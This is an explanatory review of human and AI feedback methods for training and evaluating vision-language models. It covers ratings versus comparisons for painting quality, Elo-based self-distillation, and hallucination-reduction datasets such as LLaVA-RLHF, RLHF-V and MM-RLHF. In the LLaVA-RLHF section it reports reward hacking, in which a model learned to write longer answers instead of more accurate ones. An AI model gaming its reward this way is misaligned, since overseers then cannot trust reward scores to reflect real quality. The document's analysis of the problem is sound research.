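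This control equalizes the number of verdicts, but the 612 verdicts from ratings still come from only 50 judgments. It removes the benefit of averaging because it treats each comparison separately. It is therefore good evidence that experts reproduce a single comparison more reliably than the difference between two ratings. Shah and colleagues found the same in most of their tasks.

The second control varies the number of experts. Rankings from one expert's comparisons correlated with the full panel's ranking at 0.860 on average, and rankings from one expert's ratings at 0.791. With three experts, the averages were 0.947 for comparisons and 0.910 for ratings. But an expert who compared paintings still made 612 judgments per dimension, while one who rated them made 50. The paper calls one comparing expert comparable to three raters, although 0.860 is clearly lower than 0.910.

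Neither control reduces the number of comparisons to match the number of ratings, so neither shows which method gives a better ranking for the same effort. A rough calculation suggests that ratings might do better. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how the reliability of an average grows with the number of raters. Given the correlations between experts, it implies that about nine raters per category would match the reliability of five experts making comparisons. At the experts' recorded pace, the ratings would take about 13 hours in total, compared with 108 for the comparisons. This estimate assumes that the extra raters would resemble the first five and make independent errors.

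The comparisons may also have benefited from a second look, because every expert had already studied and scored all 50 paintings before comparing any of them. Zhao and colleagues put the ratings first so that the comparisons wouldn't influence them, and they acknowledge that some familiarity may remain. Having half of the experts compare first would have shown how much the order mattered.

### From choices to an order

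To turn choices into a ranking, Zhao and colleagues used Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess players. Every painting starts at 1500. For each comparison of paintings i and j, the method first uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a different unit, to compute the result it expects, $E_{ij}$, from the gap between their current ratings, $q_i$ and $q_j$. It then moves painting i according to the difference between the actual and expected results:

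$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + K\,(o_{ij} - E_{ij})$$

The outcome $o_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K is normally 32. If two paintings are both rated 1500, the expected result is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484, while a tie changes neither rating. A favourite with an expected result of 0.75 gains only 8 points for a win, but drops 8 for a tie and 24 for a loss. The procedure goes through all the comparisons 150 times in shuffled order, with slightly smaller steps on each pass.

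As a check, Zhao and colleagues also fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model with ties, which Roger Davidson published in 1970. The chance that i wins is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{q_i}}{e^{q_i} + e^{q_j} + \nu\, e^{(q_i + q_j)/2}}$$

and the chance of a tie has the last term of the denominator on top instead. The number ν measures how readily the experts declare ties, and the fit estimates it together with the scores. With ν at 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With ν at 1, two equal paintings tie a third of the time. If one leads by 2, it wins 67 percent of the time, ties 24 percent and loses 9 percent. Ties thus provide evidence that two paintings are close.

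Both methods can work with an incomplete set of comparisons. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, and the experts judged only half of them. The comparison graph is still well connected, because any two paintings that were not compared with each other were both compared with at least one third painting.

Zhao and colleagues chose the number of pairs by having a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judge all 1,225 pairs in each category, then computing Elo ratings from random subsets. Ratings from 612 pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.986 with those from the full set, and the correlation had levelled off well before 612 pairs. Fewer pairs might therefore have been enough, but the test used only the model's comparisons, and human errors may follow a different pattern.

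### Tying the order to a scale

Elo and Davidson scores give an order and relative distances, but they don't show whether the best painting deserves a 5 or a 3. To convert them to the rating scale, Zhao and colleagues used some of the experts' ratings as anchors. For each category and dimension, they looked for two paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, and chose those on which the experts disagreed least. This gave three to six anchors. The experts must have disagreed slightly on some of them, since all five gave the same score in only 5.7 percent of cases.

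Each anchor has a target on the Elo scale, with 400 points between one score level and the next. After every pass through the comparisons, each anchor moves 15 percent of the way back towards its target. An anchor that has drifted 100 points too low, for example, rises by 15. The other paintings follow through their comparisons. A final formula converts the ratings to the 1 to 5 scale:

$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a q_i + b)$$

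The logistic curve σ keeps every score between 1 and 5, and the constants a and b are fitted to all the anchors together. The Davidson version uses the same anchors and kind of conversion, with a penalty for moving an anchor away from its target.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated both fits without the pull towards the anchors. The table compares the resulting scores. Its last column counts the combinations of category and dimension in which a statistical test found no difference between the two score distributions.

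| Methods compared | Spearman correlation | Average difference in score | Matching distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo and Davidson, both anchored | 0.995 | 0.16 | 15 of 15 |
| Elo and Davidson, both unanchored | 0.999 | 0.28 | 8 of 15 |
| Elo with and without anchors | 0.990 | 0.34 | 12 of 15 |
| Davidson with and without anchors | 0.997 | 0.44 | 5 of 15 |

The order of the paintings hardly changes without anchors, and the two methods agree on it slightly more. But the scores change by a third of a point or more on average, as expected, because pairwise models determine scores only up to a constant.

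The two anchored methods agree closely, so the choice between them matters little. Their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, because both methods use the same comparisons and anchors. Zhao and colleagues also chose the 400-point spacing after testing how well the methods agreed at several settings.

Anchoring the scores is harder across categories. No expert compared a landscape with a figure painting, so the comparison graph has separate parts that only the ratings connect, and a different panel rated each category. If the landscape panel were half a point stricter than the figure panel, its anchors and every landscape's score would be half a point too low. Only the written criteria and the reference paintings protect against this.

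### A model trained on its own comparisons

Hiring experts to label thousands of paintings is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues tried the same approach with a model's judgments. Their method, PSDistill, trains Qwen3-VL-8B to rate paintings using comparisons it made itself. The training set has about 3,000 flower-and-bird paintings and no human labels.

The model first compares all 1,225 pairs among 50 of these paintings, and Elo turns the results into ratings for this reference pool. It then compares each remaining painting with 10 random members of the pool, which is enough to roughly estimate its Elo rating. These two steps take about 31,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about 4.5 million. A logistic formula converts the ratings to scores between 1 and 5. The final stage uses GRPO, with a reward for putting paintings in the same order as these scores. Pairs with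 nearly equal scores count for less, because their order is the least certain.

Two alternatives used the same model and the same paintings. One trained the model on its own direct ratings. The other, which follows an earlier method called EvoQuality, had the model judge pairs repeatedly and learn only which painting won the majority vote. The table compares all of them with the experts' combined scores from PPaint, which average 2.95, and with the experts' plain average ratings.

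| Training labels | Spearman, combined scores | Spearman, expert ratings | Average score given | Average error, combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.504 | 0.461 | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Its own ratings | 0.557 | 0.482 | 4.25 | 1.36 |
| Majority votes | 0.628 | 0.534 | 4.27 | 1.38 |
| Elo-based scores (PSDistill) | 0.709 | 0.621 | 2.84 | 0.84 |

PSDistill raised the mean correlation from 0.504 to 0.709, and it improved the ranking of landscapes and figure paintings even though the model trained only on flowers and birds. An Elo ranking built from the original model's comparisons of the test paintings reached only 0.638. Training on many noisy comparisons seems to have averaged out some of the noise.

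Most of PSDistill's lead over majority votes comes from giving close pairs less weight, not from Elo. Without that weighting it reached 0.660, so the weighting accounts for about 60 percent of the lead. Zhao and colleagues also report the best checkpoint by mean correlation, apparently on the same 150 paintings. If so, they used the expert labels to help decide when to stop training, and the results are probably a little too favourable.

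The model trained on majority votes ranked paintings fairly well, but its scores fell in a narrow band near the top of the scale. The original model already had this problem, with an average score of 4.48, and training on majority votes did little to fix it. A vote records only which painting won, not by how much, so a model can match it by giving one painting 4.3 and the other 4.2.

PSDistill's average of 2.84 is much closer to the experts' 2.95, but no expert rating ties its scores to quality. The conversion formula always gives the lowest-rated painting in the training set a 1.19 and the highest a 4.81, so a collection of masterpieces would get the same range as a collection of student exercises. That range suits PPaint because Zhao and colleagues deliberately selected good, medium and poor paintings for it. How the model arrived at its average is also unclear, since adding a constant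 to every score would not change the ranking reward. Perhaps the average fell because scores crowded near 5 can only spread out by going down.

### When the two kinds of judgment conflict

The experts' combined scores and PSDistill both rely heavily on comparisons and Elo, which could have given PSDistill an unfair advantage. But PSDistill kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues tested it against plain ratings. This check is necessary because, in Bansal and colleagues' text-only experiment, models did better when they were evaluated with the same kind of feedback they were trained on.

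That paper's introduction gives the disagreement between ratings and comparisons as 58 percent for people and 59.4 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its tables swap the two figures. The tables also separate ties from real reversals.

| Ratings and comparisons gave | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie and a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
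| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the model's conflicts, like those in the human data, are cases where only one method produced a tie. They still matter, because the ratings and comparisons agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. With the same proportions of ties and wins, unrelated ratings and comparisons would have matched in about 33 percent of cases for people and 38 percent for the model. When the model's ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed 38 percent of the time, a higher rate than in the human data.

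The ties in the two columns also have different causes. People could choose "equal" in a comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick one response, and Bansal and colleagues asked it twice, swapping the order of the responses. They recorded a tie if its answer changed, so the order decided the answer in the 47 percent of its comparisons that count as ties.

In the human data, 13 workers gave ratings and 13 others made comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as the same annotators. Some of the conflict is therefore ordinary disagreement between people. A single worker's comparison matched the majority of three others only 62.7 percent of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. PPaint could provide a cleaner test because each expert did both tasks, but its published measures compare experts with each other, not each expert's ratings with their own comparisons.

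Differences between raters can't fully explain the conflict between scores and choices, because the AI results come from a single model. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two responses shown side by side. These ratings conflicted with the separate ratings in 58 percent of 500 cases. So either seeing the other response or inconsistency in the ratings produced as much conflict as switching from scores to choices.

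The workers' explanations suggest that people also apply different standards when they rate responses than when they compare them. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on length and on how often two names could appear. Both responses broke the rules. Workers who rated them separately checked each against the instruction and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. In the comparison, two of three workers preferred the second response. One of them chose it because it worked as a riddle, while the first was boring.

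Each kind of evaluation favoured its own kind of training, but when people rated responses, training on ratings led by only 0.7 percentage points. The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator and a different reward model. Training on comparisons led by 3.4 points when GPT-3.5-Turbo compared responses and trailed by 5.7 when it rated them. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also produced the training labels, so it was partly evaluating its own preferences. The pattern remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and used the same loss for both kinds of training, so the labels caused it, not the loss function.

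### Later tests with AI judges

Several later papers repeat the comparison with AI judges, again on text. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted conflicts the same way, including ties, and found them in 23 to 37 percent of pairs for four judge models scoring from 1 to 5. A 100-point scale reduced GPT-4o's rate from 28 to 24 percent, so a coarse scale explains some of the conflicts. The rates may be lower than in the 2023 study because *TrustJudge* balanced its data across all score levels, which probably made the average pair easier to separate.

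Ties again far outnumbered reversals in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025). A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred in 50.1 percent of cases, gave both responses the same score in 42.5 percent, and reversed the preference in 7.4 percent.

A tie loses information only when the responses really differ. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs in which one response makes appropriate use of what is known about a user and the other doesn't. Judges that scored the responses separately ordered 63.0 percent of the pairs correctly and tied 35.9 percent. When they saw both responses together, they ordered 89.0 percent correctly, so many of the tied pairs had a real difference that the separate scores didn't show.

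When two responses are equally good, a tie is the correct result, and judge models reach it far more often by scoring each response separately than by comparing the two directly. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four judge models pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Separate scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons, even though the prompt allowed it. In another test, the researchers rewrote the losing response of a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. This flipped about 35 percent of comparisons but only 9 percent of the verdicts from scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also describes judges that pick a winner between responses with almost equal scores, and often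 pick a different one when asked again.

These unstable verdicts may not matter much for building a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most of the measured inconsistency are often the least important for recovering the order, since they involve items of similar quality. Unstable verdicts matter more in preference training, because standard DPO treats labels on near-ties the same as labels on clear wins unless someone removes or down-weights the close pairs, as Zhao and colleagues did.

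## Human feedback on hallucinations: choosing an answer or correcting it

The experts who judged Chinese paintings could disagree about artistic conception without either side being wrong, but a model's caption that mentions a cat is wrong if the photograph shows only a dog. This error is a hallucination, a statement in a model's output that the image does not support. Early projects that trained vision-language models on human feedback aimed to reduce hallucinations, and they started with the label that developers already used for text chatbots, a choice between two whole answers.

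### Two captions with different errors

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red apron slicing two lemons, and a model writes two captions for it:

- Caption A: A woman in a red apron slices three lemons.
- Caption B: A woman in a blue apron slices two lemons.

A rater has to decide whether a wrong number is worse than a wrong colour, and two careful raters could easily disagree. If the rater picks caption A, the label doesn't show which words decided the choice. DPO then makes all of caption A more likely relative to all of caption B, so training favours "three" over "two" just as it favours "red" over "blue". Over many pairs, correct words should appear in chosen answers more often than wrong ones, but that difference takes many labels to show.

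Two longer descriptions might share some errors, differ in others, and also differ in length, tone and order. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one into three parts: the behaviour people want, shallow patterns that accompany it, such as favourite words, and random variation in phrasing. A choice between whole answers mixes all three, so a model can earn a high reward by learning the shallow patterns without becoming more accurate, and the random variation increases the amount of data needed for training.

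If someone instead rewrites caption A as "A woman in a red apron slices two lemons", the original and the correction differ in only one word, so the pair shows which word was wrong and what should replace it.

### Choosing the more honest answer

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected people's choices between whole answers to train LLaVA-RLHF. They describe it as the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly.

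The comparisons covered 10,000 conversations about images. For each one, the researchers sampled new versions of the last answer from their fine-tuned model, and crowdworkers compared two of them. The workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if the two tied, the more helpful or less incorrect one. The comparisons cost $3,000 in total, or 30 cents each.

Although the form had separate questions for accuracy and helpfulness, Sun and colleagues trained a single reward model on both. In training, a pair therefore looked the same whether the worker had decided it by helpfulness or by a hallucination. They mention a separate honesty model only as a possible next step.

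The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model that produced the answers, so it shared many of that model's weaknesses at reading images and sometimes missed hallucinations. The researchers therefore gave it five human-written captions of the image or, for some types of question, three written explanations of the correct answer. The model that produced the answers did not get this information. The researchers also subtracted reward for wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and for length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

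The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-4 scores the answers on both, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7 billion parameters | 87.8 | 1.8 |
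| Ordinary RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with facts and penalties | 13 billion parameters | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised general quality by up to seven points but left the hallucination score unchanged, even though the crowdworkers had treated hallucinations as the top priority. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The added facts and penalties raised the hallucination score to 2.1, but the researchers introduced them together, so the table doesn't show which helped.

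One of the paper's examples shows how a longer answer can seem better. Asked where a photograph was taken, the fine-tuned model answers that it was at the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF answers that it was in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, and adds that a large sign gives the airport's name. The reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming people to Houston, which has two large airports. The paper presents the longer answer as more helpful.

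GPT-4 scored MMHal-Bench using a list of objects and a human-written answer, without access to the images. Yu and colleagues found that it detected hallucinations unreliably and had people check the answers instead. By their count, 65.6 percent of LLaVA-RLHF's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 70.8 percent for the original LLaVA, though the two models also differ in fine-tuning data.

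### Rewriting the wrong words

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct answers instead of comparing them. They used a model called Muffin to answer 1,400 prompts, then had annotators rewrite every segment that the image contradicted. The annotated answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41 percent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 percent positions and 17 percent numbers. The corrected answer became the chosen one in a preference pair and Muffin's original the rejected one, so the corrections have the same format as comparisons.

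The ordinary DPO loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Yu and colleagues replace that sum with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the changed ones, and each token's probability depends on the input and the tokens before it. The weight γ is 5, so a changed token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of changed ones, which keeps longer answers from scoring higher just for their length. In a 64-token answer with 8 changed tokens, the changed tokens make up 42 percent of the total weight, compared with 12.5 percent if all tokens counted equally.

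Yu and colleagues tested the result on 146 prompts and had people mark the hallucinations in each answer. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination. The researchers also trained Muffin on VQAv2, an older dataset of short questions about images with human answers.

| Training added to Muffin | Any type | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
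| VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Corrections, weighted DPO (RLHF-V) | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8 percent reduction in hallucinations, covers only objects. Across all types of hallucination, the rate fell from 74.7 to 55.5 percent, a reduction of about a quarter, and training on VQAv2 alone produced half of that. Training on VQAv2 did not reduce object hallucinations, so the reduction there came from the corrections.

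The weighting seems to matter much less than the corrections. With ordinary DPO the overall rate was 57.5 percent, three more answers out of 146 than with the weighting, and ordinary DPO did better on numbers. One reason may be that a correction already focuses the loss on the right place, because the tokens before the first change are identical in both answers and have identical probabilities, so they cancel in the ordinary DPO loss.

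Yu and colleagues also compared corrections with choices directly. They replaced their corrections with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's human preferences about hallucination and plotted the hallucination rate against the amount of data. The rate fell faster with corrections. Training on 200 corrections brought it to roughly the same level as training on all 2,200 preferences, and it was still falling at 1,400 corrections, the most they had.

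This result favors corrections, but the comparison isn't completely even. The corrections fixed Muffin's own mistakes, while the LLaVA-RLHF preferences were between answers from another model, which may make different mistakes. A fairer test would have people choose between two of Muffin's answers. The two kinds of label also take different amounts of work, since 200 corrected answers contain about 530 rewritten segments. The result shows that a model learns more from a correction than from a choice, but without annotation times it can't show whether the model learns more per hour of human work.

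Corrections also have little effect on what an answer leaves out. Annotators fixed false statements, so they would leave a description unchanged if it ignored half the picture but said nothing false. On LLaVA-Bench, RLHF-V scored 3.8 points higher than Muffin in conversation, but 4.4 points lower on detailed description and 6.1 points lower on complex reasoning. Each category has only 30 questions, so these differences are uncertain.

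Another experiment, in the paper's appendix, shows a risk of training a model on better text than it can write. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions from GPT-4V, a much stronger system. The model then mentioned far more objects, and its overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5 to 75.3 percent. It had learned to write in as much detail as GPT-4V without being able to recognize as much in images. A human correction could have a similar effect if it depends on something the model can't make out, such as the hands of a small clock, though most corrections leave the rest of the model's text unchanged.

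### After the first human datasets

The models in both projects are now several generations old, and much of the later work replaced human labels with cheaper ones. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) describe the main alternatives. Some researchers use AI feedback, including from models that check an answer claim by claim. Others insert errors into good answers to create the rejected answers for comparisons, or use questions whose final answers a program can check.

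*DT2IT-MRM* also describes weaknesses in each. A judge model that can't answer a question correctly can't reliably identify the right one of two answers, and a correct final answer may follow from faulty reasoning. A reward model trained on inserted errors can learn to recognize the editing instead of the mistake. RLHF-V's pairs might have a related problem, because the chosen answers contain phrases written by people and the rejected ones don't. DPO can learn such a difference from the text alone.

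### Ranking answers and giving reasons

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used human judgment again, on a much larger scale. They selected about 30,000 questions covering images, videos and safety from 10 million existing samples, and collected answers from strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 50 annotators worked for two months, and eight experts checked quality.

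Annotators scored each answer on faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, using five defined levels for each, and wrote a short reason for the scores. They then ranked all the answers to a question and explained the ranking. The dataset's preference pairs, about 120,000 in total, come from these rankings rather than from separate choices. A ranking of four answers produces up to six pairs, so one mistake in it can affect several of them.

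Ties would have produced no pairs, so annotators wrote a correct answer when all the answers were equally bad, and added errors to make a bad one when all were equally good. The dataset therefore mixes ranked model answers, human-written answers and answers with deliberate errors.

Zhang and colleagues used the annotators' written reasons to train a critique-based reward model. The reasons were brief, so the team first had GPT-4o expand them without adding new claims. The model writes a critique of each answer, then gives a score based on the answer and the critique. Its training loss combines a loss for reproducing the critique with the usual Bradley-Terry loss for scoring the preferred answer higher.

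They tested several versions on 170 held-out pairs. The last column is the share of questions for which the model ordered every pair correctly.

| Reward model | Pairs correct | All pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 74% | 50% |
| Trained on scores only | 75% | 50% |
| Trained with the annotators' short reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Trained with expanded reasons | 85% | 67% |
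| Same, but given the human critique at test time | 93% | 87% |

Critiques helped most on long answers, where accuracy rose from 70 to 100 percent with expanded reasons. On short answers it fell from 79 to 71 percent. This fits the idea that a verdict on a long answer doesn't show where the errors are, but a written reason can. The final row is less informative than it looks, because the annotators wrote their critiques while judging the same answers, so a critique can reveal which one they preferred.

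Judging by the percentages, the 170 pairs come from only about 46 questions, so a few questions can change the results a lot. The paper's results by category also imply that the model trained on scores alone got all pairs right for 57 percent of questions, so the reported 50 percent seems to be wrong. If so, the annotators' short reasons made no difference on this measure, and with the expanded reasons the model got all pairs right for five more questions.

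The annotators who labelled the training data also labelled the test pairs. On a second benchmark, the critique-based model chose correctly in 50 percent of the hallucination cases, and GPT-4o in 68 percent. GPT-4o was clearly better on this benchmark, although the paper describes the two models' results as comparable on both.

Zhang and colleagues used the reward model to adjust DPO. In ordinary DPO, β is the same for every pair. Here it depends on δ, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers:

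$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left(1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

The paper's defaults are $\beta_0$ = 0.1 and w = k = 0.5. These give a β of 0.111 to a pair with a gap of 0.5, and 0.143 to a pair with a gap of 4. At the start of training, the size of a pair's update is proportional to β, so clear preferences count for more than close ones, but at most 1.5 times as much as a tie.

### Better answers with as many hallucinations

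The paper's abstract reports a 19.5 percent gain in conversation and a 60 percent gain in safety for LLaVA-OV-7B, while its introduction gives averages of 11 and 57 percent. The detailed results for that model show where it improved:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation score (LLaVA-Wild) | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Average rate of unsafe behaviour | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| MMHal-Bench average score | 3.22 | 4.08 |
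| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 38.54% | 38.54% |
| Descriptions that mention an absent object | 44.0% | 41.7% |

The average score on MMHal-Bench rose a lot, but exactly as many answers contained a hallucination as before. Similarly, LLaVA-RLHF clearly improved in general quality, but its hallucinations did not decrease until the researchers added facts and penalties. Both projects trained on an overall preference that combined accuracy with other qualities. A model can satisfy such a preference by becoming more helpful or safer, which may be easier than learning to interpret images more accurately.

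Mixed criteria are one of several possible causes. MM-RLHF kept the vision encoder fixed during training, which limits how much a model's visual perception can improve, and strong models from 2024 had fewer obvious errors for annotators to find. The dataset includes separate scores for faithfulness, but Zhang and colleagues say training methods do not yet make full use of them. Training a model only on pairs where one answer was more faithful would show how much mixing the criteria matters.

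The pairs may also favour a writing style. *DT2IT-MRM* points out that the chosen answers in MM-RLHF often come from the stronger models in a fixed set, so a reward model may learn to recognize how those models write. For new training data, *DT2IT-MRM* generates all the answers to a question with the same model. To clean older datasets, including MM-RLHF, it has several reward models vote on each pair. Of the labels that the vote contradicts, it reverses the half with the strongest disagreement. This may correct some human mistakes, but it assumes that the reward models are right when they strongly disagree with the annotators.

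### How well people agree about visual errors

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed, but they acknowledge that skilled annotators found it hard to spot small differences between long answers. Newer studies give some idea of how much people disagree about such answers.

The most relevant study is *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* by Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), who collected 18,400 answers from five vision-language models and 1,600 answers that people wrote with deliberate errors, in four languages. Three trained annotators marked the hallucinated parts of each answer. They agreed most on the human-written errors and least on randomly chosen model outputs.

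Tests that use planted errors will tend to overstate how well people agree about real ones, because planted errors are usually clear and come one at a time. A model's own mistakes are less clear and less neatly separated. Most of the random answers also had no marked errors, so annotators had to stay alert while reading many that seemed fine.

In one example, a model wrote in French that a black sheep was grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked this as an invention, but one marked four short segments, another marked two long ones, and the third marked the whole answer. The overlap between any two of them averaged about 59 percent (the characters both marked divided by the characters either marked). RLHF-V's weighted loss depends on this kind of boundary, so if these three had rewritten the parts they marked, the loss would have given extra weight to different words for each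 annotator.

Mickus and colleagues also had to decide in advance what counted as an error. They counted claims that nobody could check from the image as hallucinations, but not expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". Without such rules, annotators could see the same things in an image and still disagree about the answer.

People agree much more when judging short answers that can be checked. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators marked proposed answers to questions about images as correct or incorrect, and agreed 98.3 percent of the time. Agreement was still high after correcting for chance, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The correction matters because annotators would often agree by chance if nearly all the answers got the same mark.

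Scores for longer outputs vary more. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), annotators with graduate-level training scored model outputs about scientific figures from 0 to 100. On the 39 outputs that two people scored, their scores differed by 7.6 points on average, enough to reverse the order of two outputs of similar quality.

Direct comparisons don't always work better. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), people compared texts and images by judging which of two items was more similar to a third. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed on 52.8 percent of 161 comparisons, barely more than the 50 percent expected from random choices. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six people chose which of two images better matched a text, and the researchers had designed each pair so that one image was correct. Average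 agreement beyond chance was 0.68, but it ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 between pairs of raters. Neither study tested long answers, but as in the caption study, people seem to agree more when the items clearly differ.

### Missed errors and the cost of finding them

A missed error does less damage when annotators correct an answer than when they choose between two. If an annotator correcting an answer overlooks a wrong colour, the error stays in both the chosen and the rejected version, so DPO does little to make it more or less likely. But if a rater choosing between two answers overlooks the error and picks the answer that contains it, training favours it. Correction can also introduce an error when an annotator changes something that was right, and the loss then gives that mistake extra weight.

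Careful reading takes a lot of time. Zhang and colleagues give two different averages for how long annotators spent on a long question, six minutes and more than eight. At those rates, the 9,575 long image questions alone took between about 960 and 1,280 hours. LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons were far cheaper at 30 cents each, but workers made only one choice per pair and had little incentive to check every detail.

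Help from models may make human judgments more accurate as well as cheaper. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a study of text-only preferences, a language model working under human guidance matched verified labels more often than people working without assistance. The difference was largest on objective questions, where the model could use tools to check facts. The guided model matched 87 percent of the labels on objective questions and 77 percent on subjective ones. When it could also look up similar examples that people had already labelled, it matched 93 and 84 percent.

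## Ranked chains of captions in place of single pairs

When a preference pair contains two separately written answers, DPO makes the whole rejected answer less likely relative to the chosen one, even if only one detail in it is wrong. *HII-DPO* (2026) reduces the problem by looking for pairs whose answers start with the same text and diverge at one sentence. This narrows the signal to the error, but the label still can't show that a caption with one mistake is better than one with three.

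Blume and colleagues replace the pair with a ranking of several captions for the same video. Rankings by people are expensive, and some captions have no natural order. In one of the paper's examples, an image shows an empty table, but one caption mentions a bowl of fruit on it and another a pitcher of water. Neither caption is clearly worse, so making raters rank them would only add noise.

### An order known in advance

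The method gets around both problems by having a language model degrade a good caption one error at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first writes a detailed caption from the video and its existing human captions. A program then randomly picks a type of error that could apply to the caption, and Claude adds one error of that type, keeping the rest of the text and all earlier errors. A chain of four captions might look like this:

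1. A man in a green jacket pours tea into two cups, then opens a window.
2. A man in a red jacket pours tea into two cups, then opens a window.
3. A man in a red jacket pours tea into three cups, then opens a window.
4. A man in a red jacket pours tea into three cups, then closes a window.

Caption 4 contains every error in captions 2 and 3 plus one more, so it is the least accurate no matter how someone weighs colours, numbers and actions, and nobody has to judge the captions. They also have almost the same length and wording, so a model can't learn from them to prefer longer captions. However, the order doesn't show how much worse each caption is than the one before it, and a wrong jacket colour counts as one error, just as a wrong action does.

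Earlier work, such as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), inserted errors to make single pairs. Picking the error type at random seems to help. When Claude chose the errors itself, it mostly changed objects and their attributes, and a model trained on those chains scored 7.48 out of 10 for relevance, compared with 7.67 when the error types were random.

People checked 100 of the chains and found that 89 were in the right order. In eight of the other 11, the first caption already contained an error, and editing a wrong detail can accidentally correct it. The degradation caused the remaining three failures.

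### The probability of a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which someone picks the best of all the captions, then the best of those left, and so on. If caption i has the score $r_i$, the probability of the full order is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{r_j}}$$

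*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives a version for rankings in its appendix. Each caption's score is the same β-scaled log ratio as in the ordinary DPO loss. With two captions, the ranking formula is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose the four captions about the man and the tea have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The probability of the correct order is then

$$\frac{20.09}{31.19} \times \frac{7.39}{11.11} \times \frac{2.72}{3.72} = 0.644 \times 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.313$$

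Before training, all four scores are zero, so each of the 24 possible orders has a probability of 4.2 percent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct order's probability, and it falls from 3.18 to 1.16 in this example.

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparing a set of chosen responses with a set of rejected ones, instead of ranking the responses. Blume and colleagues apply this method with caption 1 as the only chosen response, so the probability is the first factor above, 0.644. Their pairwise DPO baseline uses only captions 1 and 2.

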